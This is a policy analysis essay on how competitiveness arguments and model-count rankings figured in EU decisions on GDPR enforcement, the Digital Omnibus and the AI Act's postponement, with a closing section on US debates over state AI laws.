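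The totals swing because the maximum fine depends on a company's turnover. Nine of the ten largest fines hit big technology companies, and Ireland imposed eight of them because most of these companies have their European headquarters there. The investigations also take years. Ireland opened the TikTok case in September 2021 and decided it in April 2025, so if Draghi's report had discouraged authorities from opening new cases, fines might not fall until 2028. DLA Piper's totals also leave out confidential fines and may include some that companies later overturned on appeal.

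### Italy and ChatGPT

Individual AI cases show more clearly how regulators behave. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal ground for training on it, gave out false information about individuals and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate.

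In April the Garante set out its conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object, ask users their age, and base its training on either consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest, under Article 6 of the GDPR, lets an organisation use data without consent if its need outweighs the effect on the people concerned. OpenAI made the most urgent changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it became unavailable.

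The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. It also said the Garante's approach undermined Italy's AI ambitions. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

The competitiveness argument explains little of this. The Garante lifted its block while politicians were complaining, but by then OpenAI had met the regulator's first demands. The Garante imposed the fine three months after Draghi's report, and in January 2025 it moved against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Its only defeat came from judges, who decide whether a fine is lawful, not whether it is good for Italian industry.

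### Ireland and Meta's training data

In spring 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts and photos, relying on legitimate interest as its legal basis. The privacy group noyb complained to eleven national authorities. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, and called the pause "a step backwards for European innovation".

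On 4 September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board replied in December with Opinion 28/2024, which allows developers to rely on legitimate interest if they pass three steps:

1. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot.
2. It must need the personal data for that purpose, so it cannot use this ground if less data would do.
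3. Its interest must outweigh the effect on people, which depends partly on whether they could have expected the use.

Developers can improve their chances at the third step by, for example, removing names, respecting websites' requests not to be copied, or giving people time to object before training starts. The Board also said that a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it is insignificant. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the company and in some cases order it to erase the model. The Board left the judgement on each model to the national authorities, so companies received a method for assessing their models but still had to apply it themselves.

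Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training, and that it would provide clearer notices, an easier objection form and more time to use it. On 21 May the DPC listed these improvements, did not stop the training, and told Meta to report by October on how well its safeguards worked. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, finding after a summary review that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Hamburg's data protection authority, which had started an urgent procedure against Meta, then dropped it. Meta began training on 27 May.

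Regulators thus let Meta do, eleven months later and with better safeguards, roughly what it had planned in 2024. By May 2025 an authority that refused outright would have had a weak legal position. The Garante had accepted legitimate interest as a possible ground in April 2023, and in October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Dutch tennis association, that a purely commercial interest can qualify. The DPC had also asked for the Board's opinion five days before Draghi's report came out. Meta had complained about lost innovation throughout, and the competitiveness argument may still have made regulators quicker or more accommodating, but no public document shows whether it did.

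### Competitiveness in the regulators' own words

The argument has affected regulators' vocabulary. In July 2025 the Board issued its Helsinki Statement, subtitled "A fundamental rights approach to innovation and competitiveness". The statement promised templates, checklists and more contact with companies. France's CNIL published AI recommendations days before the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented them as support for responsible innovation.

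None of these texts cites a count of models, and neither does Opinion 28/2024, whose reasoning is legal. The promised templates could make compliance cheaper without weakening the law, which is close to what von Grafenstein proposed in his review of the evidence on innovation. Such changes would not show up in the fines.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its data part would have changed which information the GDPR covers. For example, a hospital might pseudonymise patient records by replacing names with codes, keep the key, and send the records to an AI company. Under the proposal, the records would not be personal data for the company if it had no realistic means of identifying the patients, so the GDPR would not apply to its use of them. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set the technical criteria for this test.

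A new Article 88c would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and would have given people an unconditional right to object. A new exemption would also have covered sensitive data, such as facts about health or religion, that ends up in training sets.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymised data |
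| Legal ground for AI training | New Article 88c | No new article, only a clarification of the existing ground |
| Sensitive data in AI training | New exemption | Kept, with more safeguards |
| Cookies | Websites must obey a choice made once, for example in the browser | Existing consent rules kept, with more exceptions |
| Reporting security incidents | One EU portal | National portals |

Pressure for a change had been building before Draghi's speech. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) describes the package as a response to his 2024 report, and Germany wanted the GDPR amended. But the Commission's own evaluation in 2024 did not call for large-scale reform, according to *The Draghi Dilemma*, a guest post for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum by Christopher Kuner, a specialist in data protection law. In July 2025 the Commission brought together companies, civil society groups and academics,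 including Kuner, and they concluded that the GDPR needed no major changes. The call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus, which ran in September and October, did not mention the GDPR.

The figures attached to the package concern costs. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. Simmons & Simmons' *Digital Omnibus Update* cites two estimates from the accompanying staff document, of €1 billion and €500 million, for savings from exempting certain cloud contracts from another law, the Data Act. If the €5 billion includes these sums, almost a third of it is unrelated to the GDPR.

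*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, the study in which officials normally compare options and estimate their effects. Germany wanted one, and governments discussed its absence in June 2026.

### Eleven months in the Council

Member states removed the most far-reaching changes early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the omission of the new definition of personal data and the Commission's new powers. In April 2026 member states also removed Article 88c, which covered AI developers' reliance on legitimate interest. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026) gives the reasons. Data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, so the article would add no legal certainty. Several governments also objected that the GDPR is supposed to apply to every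 technology in the same way, a point the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) attributes to Latvia. Others worried that the article would seem to rank one legal ground above the rest, or that an unconditional right to object would be hard to honour once a model exists.

The headline of Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* is misleading, because companies can still rely on legitimate interest under Article 6 of the GDPR, as Meta does. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, confirmed this in an introductory recital, with the caveat that people's rights, particularly children's, may outweigh the company's interest. Users also lost out when the article was dropped from the draft, because the GDPR's existing right to object lets a company refuse if it has compelling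 reasons.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The three probably had different reasons, since Germany had wanted to amend the GDPR while Austria and Estonia had seen no need to. In its position, the Council asks the Commission to study whether the obligations on small and medium-sized companies are proportionate.

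Parliament had no position by early December. It gave the file jointly to its industry and civil liberties committees, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and members tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and cookies. noyb, which opposes the competitiveness argument, graded members on those amendments in its *Ranking*. Rudl had reported that Parliament would settle its position in February 2027. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks had paused because of divisions inside the European People's Party, the largest group.

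Parliament and the Council cannot start negotiating until Parliament has a position. In March, national leaders asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, but the data part will miss that date and has not changed the GDPR. The EU split off the part on the AI Act, which became law in July.

### Did the rankings move either one?

A search of the decisions' own documents found many references to competitiveness but no ranking. The introduction to the draft law refers to "the competitiveness challenge of the Union". Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said the Council's version would "boost competitiveness and innovation", according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The draft law has no impact assessment, which is where a count that had guided the choice between options would most likely appear. The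 lack of a count is therefore weaker evidence that rankings had no influence than it would be for an ordinary EU law.

The timing is more consistent with the competitiveness argument influencing the proposal than influencing enforcement. Between July and November 2025, the official position moved from making no major changes to narrowing the definition of personal data, and Draghi called for "radical simplification" during that period. But on 4 September, twelve days before his speech, the Court of Justice had ruled that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. The Commission presented its new definition as a clarification of such rulings. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, whose office oversees the EU institutions' use of data, replied that it "would significantly narrow the concept", so the ruling better explains why the Commission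 revisited the definition than how far the change went. Kuner also mentions criticism from the Trump administration as a source of pressure.

No one has compared officials who heard the counts with officials who did not. The Council's decisions provide only rough evidence. Its members could easily have heard Draghi's figures in 2025, yet they still deleted the provisions closest to his demands. The counts therefore probably did not persuade most governments, though some may have voted for the remaining exemptions because of them.

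Complaints about Ireland, which are older than any AI ranking, offer another explanation for both enforcement and reform. Privacy groups and other authorities had accused the DPC for years of being slow and lenient with the American companies on which Ireland's economy depends. In the case that led to the record €1.2 billion fine, the DPC had not proposed a fine, and the Board ordered it to impose one. The DPC's negotiated settlement with Meta on AI training looks much like its earlier handling of these companies. The complaints also led to a regulation on handling cross-border cases, which the Commission proposed in July 2023, more than a year before Draghi's report, and the EU adopted in November 2025.

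The competitiveness argument probably helped put the GDPR into the package in autumn 2025. The model counts were one part of that argument, along with the cost studies, German pressure and Draghi's authority, and no public evidence separates their effect from that of the others. The evidence shows that the argument affected how regulators describe their work, but shows no effect on their enforcement decisions.

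### Defenders and reformers

Kuner objects to Draghi's reasoning more than to reform itself. He notes that Draghi bases his criticism of the GDPR on a single American study, the one on cloud costs, and cites no European scholarship. He also complains that Draghi never mentions that the GDPR protects a fundamental right in the EU's Charter. Kuner is not surprised that such a law creates economic inefficiencies, because efficiency is not one of its main goals.

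This last point proves less than he suggests. A right can justify a cost, but if two rules protect people equally well, the cheaper one is better, and only a study of costs can show which one that is. His legal warning is stronger. The Court of Justice can strike down a reform that cuts into the core of the right, which would leave companies with more uncertainty than before. He also predicted that a radical reform would not help competitiveness soon, because the original GDPR took years and thousands of amendments. The thousand amendments now in Parliament support that prediction.

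Other defenders focus on what people would lose. EDRi (2026) argues that lawmakers should not change the definition of personal data, because it determines whether any of the GDPR's protections apply. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used their right to see their own data to defend their rights at work. In November 2026 a coalition of organisations appealed to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, in a text published by LDH, the French human rights league (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

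Reformers think the Council has removed the substance of the package. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* calls the Council's changes a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market had recommended Article 88c and the exemption for sensitive data, and it particularly regrets the loss of Article 41a, which would have let the Commission, rather than the Board, interpret a key concept. The Board and Wiewiórowski's office had asked lawmakers to delete that article. Reformers can fairly point out that the authorities were defending their own powers. The authorities could answer that the GDPR leaves interpretation to independent regulators because the Commission is a political body.

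The two sides hold similar views on Article 88c. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the article "clarifies, but it does not transform", since companies could already use the legal ground it names. It adds that a right to object means little once a model has been trained on someone's data. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, accepts that Europe's rules have become too complicated, but finds that only a few of the omnibus's provisions simplify anything. He argues that businesses invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable.

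The deeper disagreement is over whether the GDPR prohibits what AI companies in Europe want to do or leaves them unsure what it allows. If the problem is uncertainty, faster opinions from the Board would help more than a new statute. The four large American developers had stopped delaying public models in Europe by early 2026, although the GDPR's text had not changed, which gives some support to that view. Reformers can reply that those companies had enough money to wait for an answer. Meta needed eleven months, an opinion from the Board and a win in a German court to settle one legal question, and a start-up with a year's funding might not have survived the wait.

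## The AI Act, from negotiation to postponement

The EU has not yet changed the GDPR, but it amended the AI Act less than two years after the Act entered into force. Companies and governments had also pushed for lighter rules in the last months of negotiation in 2023. Letters and papers are available from both that campaign and the later one to amend the Act. Anyone can search them for figures and compare them with what the campaigners obtained.

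### The executives' letter

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it had no obvious place in the scheme. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for such models whatever their use. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text with duties for the makers of every foundation model, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*.

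On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives asked the EU to rewrite Parliament's text. Fortune (2023) listed the heads of Siemens and Renault and Meta's chief AI scientist among them. In their open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they predicted that disproportionate costs and liability would drive innovative companies abroad and make investors withdraw. Europe would then face "a critical productivity gap between the two sides of the Atlantic". The letter contains no count of models, companies or investments. The signatories assumed that Europe was already behind and forecast a wider gap.

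They accepted that the law should enforce a duty of care in developing models, standard labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release. But they objected to writing detailed duties into a statute when nobody knew much about the risks. They wanted a body of experts to apply broad principles and adjust them over time.

TIME reports that Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose investment firm had backed Mistral, and Cédric O, formerly President Macron's digital minister, helped organise the letter. O was also an adviser to Mistral and one of its owners, but he appears on the list of signatories only under his former office. The signatories included all three of Mistral's founders but nobody from Aleph Alpha, then Germany's best-known developer of language models.

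### Two companies and three governments

In October 2023 Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (European AI Forum, 2023), a statement that Aleph Alpha joined, describes it as imposing transparency duties on every foundation model and additional duties on "very capable" ones. Google (2023) suggested that any additional tier should depend on what a model can do.

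Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted the Act to regulate applications but not the underlying models. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said on a panel that month that "we don't need to regulate foundational technology at all". Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, warned on the same panel of rules that giant companies could manage but a company like Aleph Alpha might not. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told TIME that regulating applications was the only way to stop American companies from capturing the rules. O said the Act could "kill" Mistral.

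Both companies had good access to their governments. O and Mensch sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. The state of Baden-Württemberg used Aleph Alpha's software in its administration, and Germany's digital minister hoped the federal administration would use it too. Habeck appeared at the press conference where Aleph Alpha announced $500 million in funding, and said that Europe would not gain much from having "the best regulation but no European companies".

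French leaders made the same argument. Finance minister Bruno Le Maire said that "before regulating, we must innovate", and named Mistral as a promising company. Macron, who in June had announced €500 million for AI "champions", said he did not want regulation that would stifle innovation.

On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany, the three largest EU economies, rejected the tiers in a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in applications, not in the technology itself, and that binding norms for models were "un-tested". They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document listing facts such as the model's size, intended uses, known limits and the results of tests for bias and security. Other companies could report breaches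 to a new governance body. Sanctions would follow only if developers kept breaking the code and an impact assessment supported them.

The three governments wrote of "the global race of AI", but their paper contains no figures on models, investment or compliance costs. Press reports added a commercial argument for some rules that is not in the paper. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the governments wanted the code to cover small European providers as well as large ones because they feared customers would trust an exempt company less.

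The Commission backed down the next day and offered to keep two tiers, with only a non-binding code for the most powerful models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said Parliament could not accept the three governments' plan. AI researchers warned the German government that an Act that did not cover foundation models would be a historic failure. The German AI Association (2023), whose chairman and chief executive had signed the June letter, welcomed the search for a middle way. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, still described the Council as divided.

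France proposed duties for general-purpose models in May 2022, a year before Mistral existed, and opposed them once it had a developer of its own. Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' "U-turn" to pressure from domestic AI companies, and the order of events supports that. But ChatGPT appeared between France's proposal and its reversal, and Italy signed the November paper without having a comparable company to protect. The position also predated the paper. Economy ministers of the three countries had met in Rome in late October, and their press release promised to cut "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". The paper repeats the phrase.

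No ranking played a visible part in any of this. Ministers instead named particular companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Similarly, American senators in the 1970s paid more attention to Wardell's list of missing heart drugs than to Peltzman's estimate of how many drugs had never appeared.

### What the final text kept

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
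|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | Assess and reduce risks, check training data, document and register the model | Publish a model card | Document the model, inform customers, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
| Extra duties for the largest | None, because the full duties covered all | None | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
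| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer. Officials can estimate training compute before a model is finished, whereas measuring capability, Google's preferred criterion, requires agreed tests.

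The three governments therefore lost on the two points they had stressed most, binding duties and a second tier. But Parliament gave up its demand that every developer assess and reduce risks, and no Mistral model of December 2023 came near the threshold. Developers who release smaller models openly are exempt from most of the documentation duties, which suited Mistral. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission could not fine model makers until a year after their duties began. These provisions partly preserved the codes and the observation period in the November paper.

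Macron attacked the December deal three days later in a speech in Toulouse. He said that France was level with Britain in AI, that both were far behind the United States and China, and that Britain would have no such rules for models. He warned that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented. He gave no figures for this ranking. The speech came too late to shape the deal, and in February 2024 France and the other governments approved the text unanimously.

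Aleph Alpha soon stopped competing on language models, the business its supporters had wanted to protect. In September 2024, almost a year before any of the Act's duties for models applied, Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. He blamed the market, though a supporter of looser rules could argue that fear of the law had put off investors.

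### Draghi's report and its counts

Draghi delivered his report to the Commission on 9 September 2024, five weeks after the Act entered into force. heise online's *Draghi competition report* gives the report's main model count, in which American developers had made 73% of the foundation models released since 2017 and Chinese developers 15%. The report's summary volume rounds the American share to around 70%. The remaining 12% covers the EU and every other country, including Britain, Canada and Israel. A running total over seven years changes slowly, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any recent law. The figures of 40 and three that Draghi quoted a year later were counts of notable models from a single year.

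According to heise online's summary, Draghi's report attributed the American lead mainly to the size of the three big American cloud companies, their partnerships with developers such as OpenAI, and the supply of venture capital. EU companies received 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, against 61% for American ones. Draghi called the ambitions behind the GDPR and the AI Act praiseworthy, but warned that complexity and overlaps between the laws could hold back European AI. He was much harsher when he presented the report, saying of European legislation that "we are killing our companies", according to the Italian news agency ANSA.

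His report's one specific complaint about the Act's treatment of models is that some leading models already exceed the compute threshold. Lawmakers set the threshold to catch leading models, so this alone is a weak objection. A stronger objection is that a fixed threshold will reach more companies, including smaller ones, as computing gets cheaper.

The report's most repeated figures are that the EU has "around 100 tech-focused laws" and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. The count of laws comes from *A dataset on EU legislation for the digital world* (2024) by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. The dataset lists measures in twelve policy areas, including privacy, competition, research, industrial policy, law enforcement and finance. A law that funds research can therefore count the same as one that restricts the use of data. The dataset also includes laws from earlier decades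 and proposals that the EU has not yet adopted.

Publications that use the dataset give different totals and descriptions. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, cites 101 laws adopted and 24 in preparation. *Balancing EU Digital Regulation* (2024), published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's blog, counted about 45 laws at the end of 2019 and 98 in 2024, and called this 30% inflation a year. The compound rate is nearer 17% over five years, or 21% over four. In July 2025, *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2025) described nearly 100 "new" laws in a decade, although the dataset includes older ones. Zenner and Marcus, who both worked on the research behind the original count, listed 20 essential laws in *The top 20 digital laws that all digital policy experts should know* (2025).

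Most companies deal with only a few of the 270 regulators. Cullen International (2024), the consultancy that supplied the figure, added up the agencies that oversee digital networks in each of the 27 member states, an average of ten per country. A telecoms company that operates in all 27 does deal with the whole list, which was the problem Draghi was describing, but a start-up in Lyon deals mainly with the French agencies. Draghi gave no American figure for comparison. The United States has 50 state attorneys general and a utility commission in every state, which makes about 100 bodies before counting federal agencies.

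These counts are still informative, because digital laws did multiply quickly after 2019 and a small firm has to find out which ones apply to it. But Bruegel's researchers responded to their own list by recommending better preparation of laws and more centralised enforcement, perhaps through a new EU agency. According to another Bruegel paper, policy circles agree on subsidies for AI but have done less to analyse why Europe fell behind in models.

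Draghi's report influenced the European Commission's agenda. The Commission says that its "competitiveness compass" of January 2025 builds on his analysis, and that many of his recommendations appear in its political guidelines and in von der Leyen's instructions to her commissioners. But she published the guidelines in July 2024, about seven weeks before the report, so she had either seen drafts or already held the same views. In November 2024 Benizri and Fakirova predicted that the report might change little, like Mario Monti's 2010 report on the single market, but within a year the Commission had proposed to amend the AI Act.

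### A withdrawn directive and a request for two years

The AI Liability Directive was the first proposal to be dropped. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program can rarely prove the fault, because only the company can examine the program. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases it would also have let courts presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise.

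On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris the same day. The Commission had prepared the announcement before he spoke, though American complaints predated the speech. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that Washington had influenced the decision and said the aim was to cut red tape. A revised product liability law covers software and will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination, so it will not help the rejected applicant.

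On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 45 companies asked von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act's main duties. Silicon Canals reports that they belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of over 120 companies, and wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral signed the letter, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The signatories wrote that the rules endangered European "champions" and the ability of other industries to use AI at the scale global competition required. The passages quoted in the press contain no national counts.

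The Commission refused. The next day its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "there is no grace period, there is no pause", IAPP reported. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* added the qualifier "at this stage". In June, before the letter, the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the tools for complying were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). Virkkunen had said that a decision on the high-risk rules would depend partly on whether technical standards were finished, Pinsent Masons reported.

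Draghi asked for a pause on the high-risk rules in September, and the Commission proposed one on 19 November as part of the Digital Omnibus.

### What the Omnibus changed

The EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus much faster than the data part. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls "the very last minute". It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

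| Rules | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, exams and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |

The executives had asked for two years, so they got about half to two-thirds of that for high-risk systems and nothing for general-purpose models. But European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also makes several permanent changes:

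- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They must take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level.
- Fewer components count as safety components, so fewer products count as high-risk. Software that only assists users or improves performance is now outside the definition.
- Industrial machinery moves out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.
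- Simplified quality-management rules, which only the smallest firms could use, now extend to all small and medium-sized companies.

The law also adds a ban on "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers products designed for the purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. Users who deliberately make such images also break the law.

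### Late standards, Washington and competitiveness

Lawmakers' official reason, given in the law's introductory recitals, was that technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late. They said these delays had raised compliance costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

The Act requires a high-risk system to have, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy. A standard would turn this into tests that an engineer can run, and a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, each company has to guess what "appropriate" means and may have to redo the work later. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Officials knew about the delay before the executives wrote their letter.

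Late standards are a better argument for some postponement than for the one lawmakers adopted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties within months of confirming that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the duty. Lawmakers dropped the link to standards and made the latest dates the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early. Late standards also cannot explain why lawmakers permanently weakened the duty to train staff or moved machinery to another law.

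American pressure was strong at the time. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. On 24 November, five days after the Commission's proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in EU digital rules. American developers build most of the models above the 10²⁵ threshold, so they had most to gain from a delay to the rules for general-purpose models, but the Omnibus left those rules alone. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole power over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Postponing duties for medical devices and moving machinery out of the Act helped European manufacturers at least as much as American technology companies. These changes fit lobbying by European industry better than obedience to Washington, although a delay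 also gave the Commission a concession to point to in trade talks.

The competitiveness argument is less prominent in the law than in speeches. Only one of the 47 recitals uses the word "competitiveness", in a passage about standards for products that fall under two sets of rules. None contains a national count of models or Draghi's counts of laws and regulators. As with the data part, there was no full impact assessment in which such figures could have appeared.

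The order of events also weakens the case that the 40-to-three comparison led to the postponement, because Draghi used it in September 2025, three months after the Commission had said it was open to a pause. The figures in his 2024 report came early enough to have an effect, and the Commission's own account of its agenda shows that the report influenced it. *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (Marcelin, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, also traces the simplification drive to the report. But the report contains hundreds of pages of argument besides its counts, and it cites a survey in which more than 60% of EU companies said regulation was an obstacle to investment. That survey alone could have persuaded a commissioner that the rules should be simpler.

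Here too, nobody has tested whether hearing the counts changed lawmakers' positions. The standards would most likely have forced some delay even without any talk of falling behind. The competitiveness argument probably made the Commission more willing to ask for a delay, and it is the best available explanation of the permanent changes. No document shows that the national counts strengthened that argument.

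### Protection during the delay

According to National Law Review (2026), the 16-month delay affects people at work, at school, at the bank and in dealings with the police. An employer that uses software to sort 5,000 job applications a month will process 80,000 between August 2026 and December 2027. During that time, the Act does not require the software's maker to check its training data for bias or keep activity logs, nor does it require the employer to assign a trained person to oversee the software.

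Some of the loss will last longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin may stay on sale without complying as long as its design does not change significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that this exemption covers every later copy of the same model, even if the company sold only one before the deadline. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can go on selling the unchanged program to private employers for years. The exemption also gives companies a reason not to improve old products. All this would have been true under the old dates, but the delay lets 16 more months of products qualify.

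Other rules still apply. The GDPR limits fully automated decisions, equality law prohibits discrimination whatever tool the employer uses, and the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025. These mostly help people after something has gone wrong, whereas the high-risk rules would have made companies look for problems before selling the product.

In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions described the Omnibus package as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The package included proposed changes to the GDPR, most of which governments have since rejected. AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* criticizes the reasoning behind such packages. It notes that European leaders already worried about falling behind Japan and the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and treats Draghi's account of foundation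 models as a continuation of that story. The worry may still be correct, since Europe did miss most of the internet boom, but if Europe fell behind long before the AI Act, the Act cannot be the original cause.

Critics also won a concession on registration. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that the companies had decided were not high-risk. Data protection authorities objected in January 2026, and lawmakers kept the requirement with a shorter form. Without registration, outsiders would have had no list of the companies that had exempted themselves.

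Industry replies that duties without standards or supervisors would have protected few people. Companies would have paid lawyers to guess what the rules required, small firms would have withdrawn useful products, and some countries would have had no authority ready to check the products that remained. This is a strong argument for a short delay, and some countries did lack authorities. It is a weaker argument for a 16-month delay, and governments themselves had been slow to set up those authorities.

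Many companies wanted more than the Omnibus offered. While it was before Parliament and the Council, industry lobbyists in Germany asked for a pause on the whole Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, and for a legal duty on regulators to promote innovation. The new law does not pause the rules for general-purpose models. It tells the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays, and to publish guidelines on AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027. If the standards are late again, companies could make the same case for postponement four months before the new deadline.

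## State and federal AI rules in the United States

European politicians cite American counts as evidence that Europe is behind, and some American politicians cite Europe as evidence that regulation harms the economy. In September 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told two conferences that the American and EU economies were "virtually identical" in 1993 and that the American one was now "more than 50% larger". According to the committee's *‘We Must Do Both’*, he said this was because the United States had left the young internet largely alone, while Europe had demanded prior approval and so "killed the tech industry". He also credited American companies' success in extracting oil and gas cheaply from shale rock.

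Cruz and the White House both wanted Congress to limit state AI laws. The figure the White House cited most often was a count of more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures.

### The 1993 comparison

Cruz's figures are right at market exchange rates. The table shows each economy's output in trillions of dollars at that year's prices, rounded from World Bank data.

| | 1993 | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
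| United States | 6.9 | 14.8 | 29.2 |
| Today's 27 EU members | 6.8 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| The same 27 and the UK | 7.8 | 19.2 | 23.1 |

The American economy was about 1% larger than the combined economies of today's EU members in 1993 and 50% larger in 2024. But in 2008, eleven years after the Clinton administration published its light-touch policy for the internet, the EU's economy was 10% larger than the American one. A strong euro makes European output look bigger in dollars, and the euro was worth about $1.47 in 2008 and $1.08 in 2024. At the 2008 rate, the EU's 2024 output would have been about $26 trillion and the American lead about 11%. That lead is too low because the euro was unusually strong in 2008, but a gap that depends so heavily on the exchange rate is poor evidence about regulation.

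Economists avoid the problem by using purchasing power parity, which values both economies' output at common prices. Using this measure, Draghi's 2024 report put the gap in total output at 12% in 2023.

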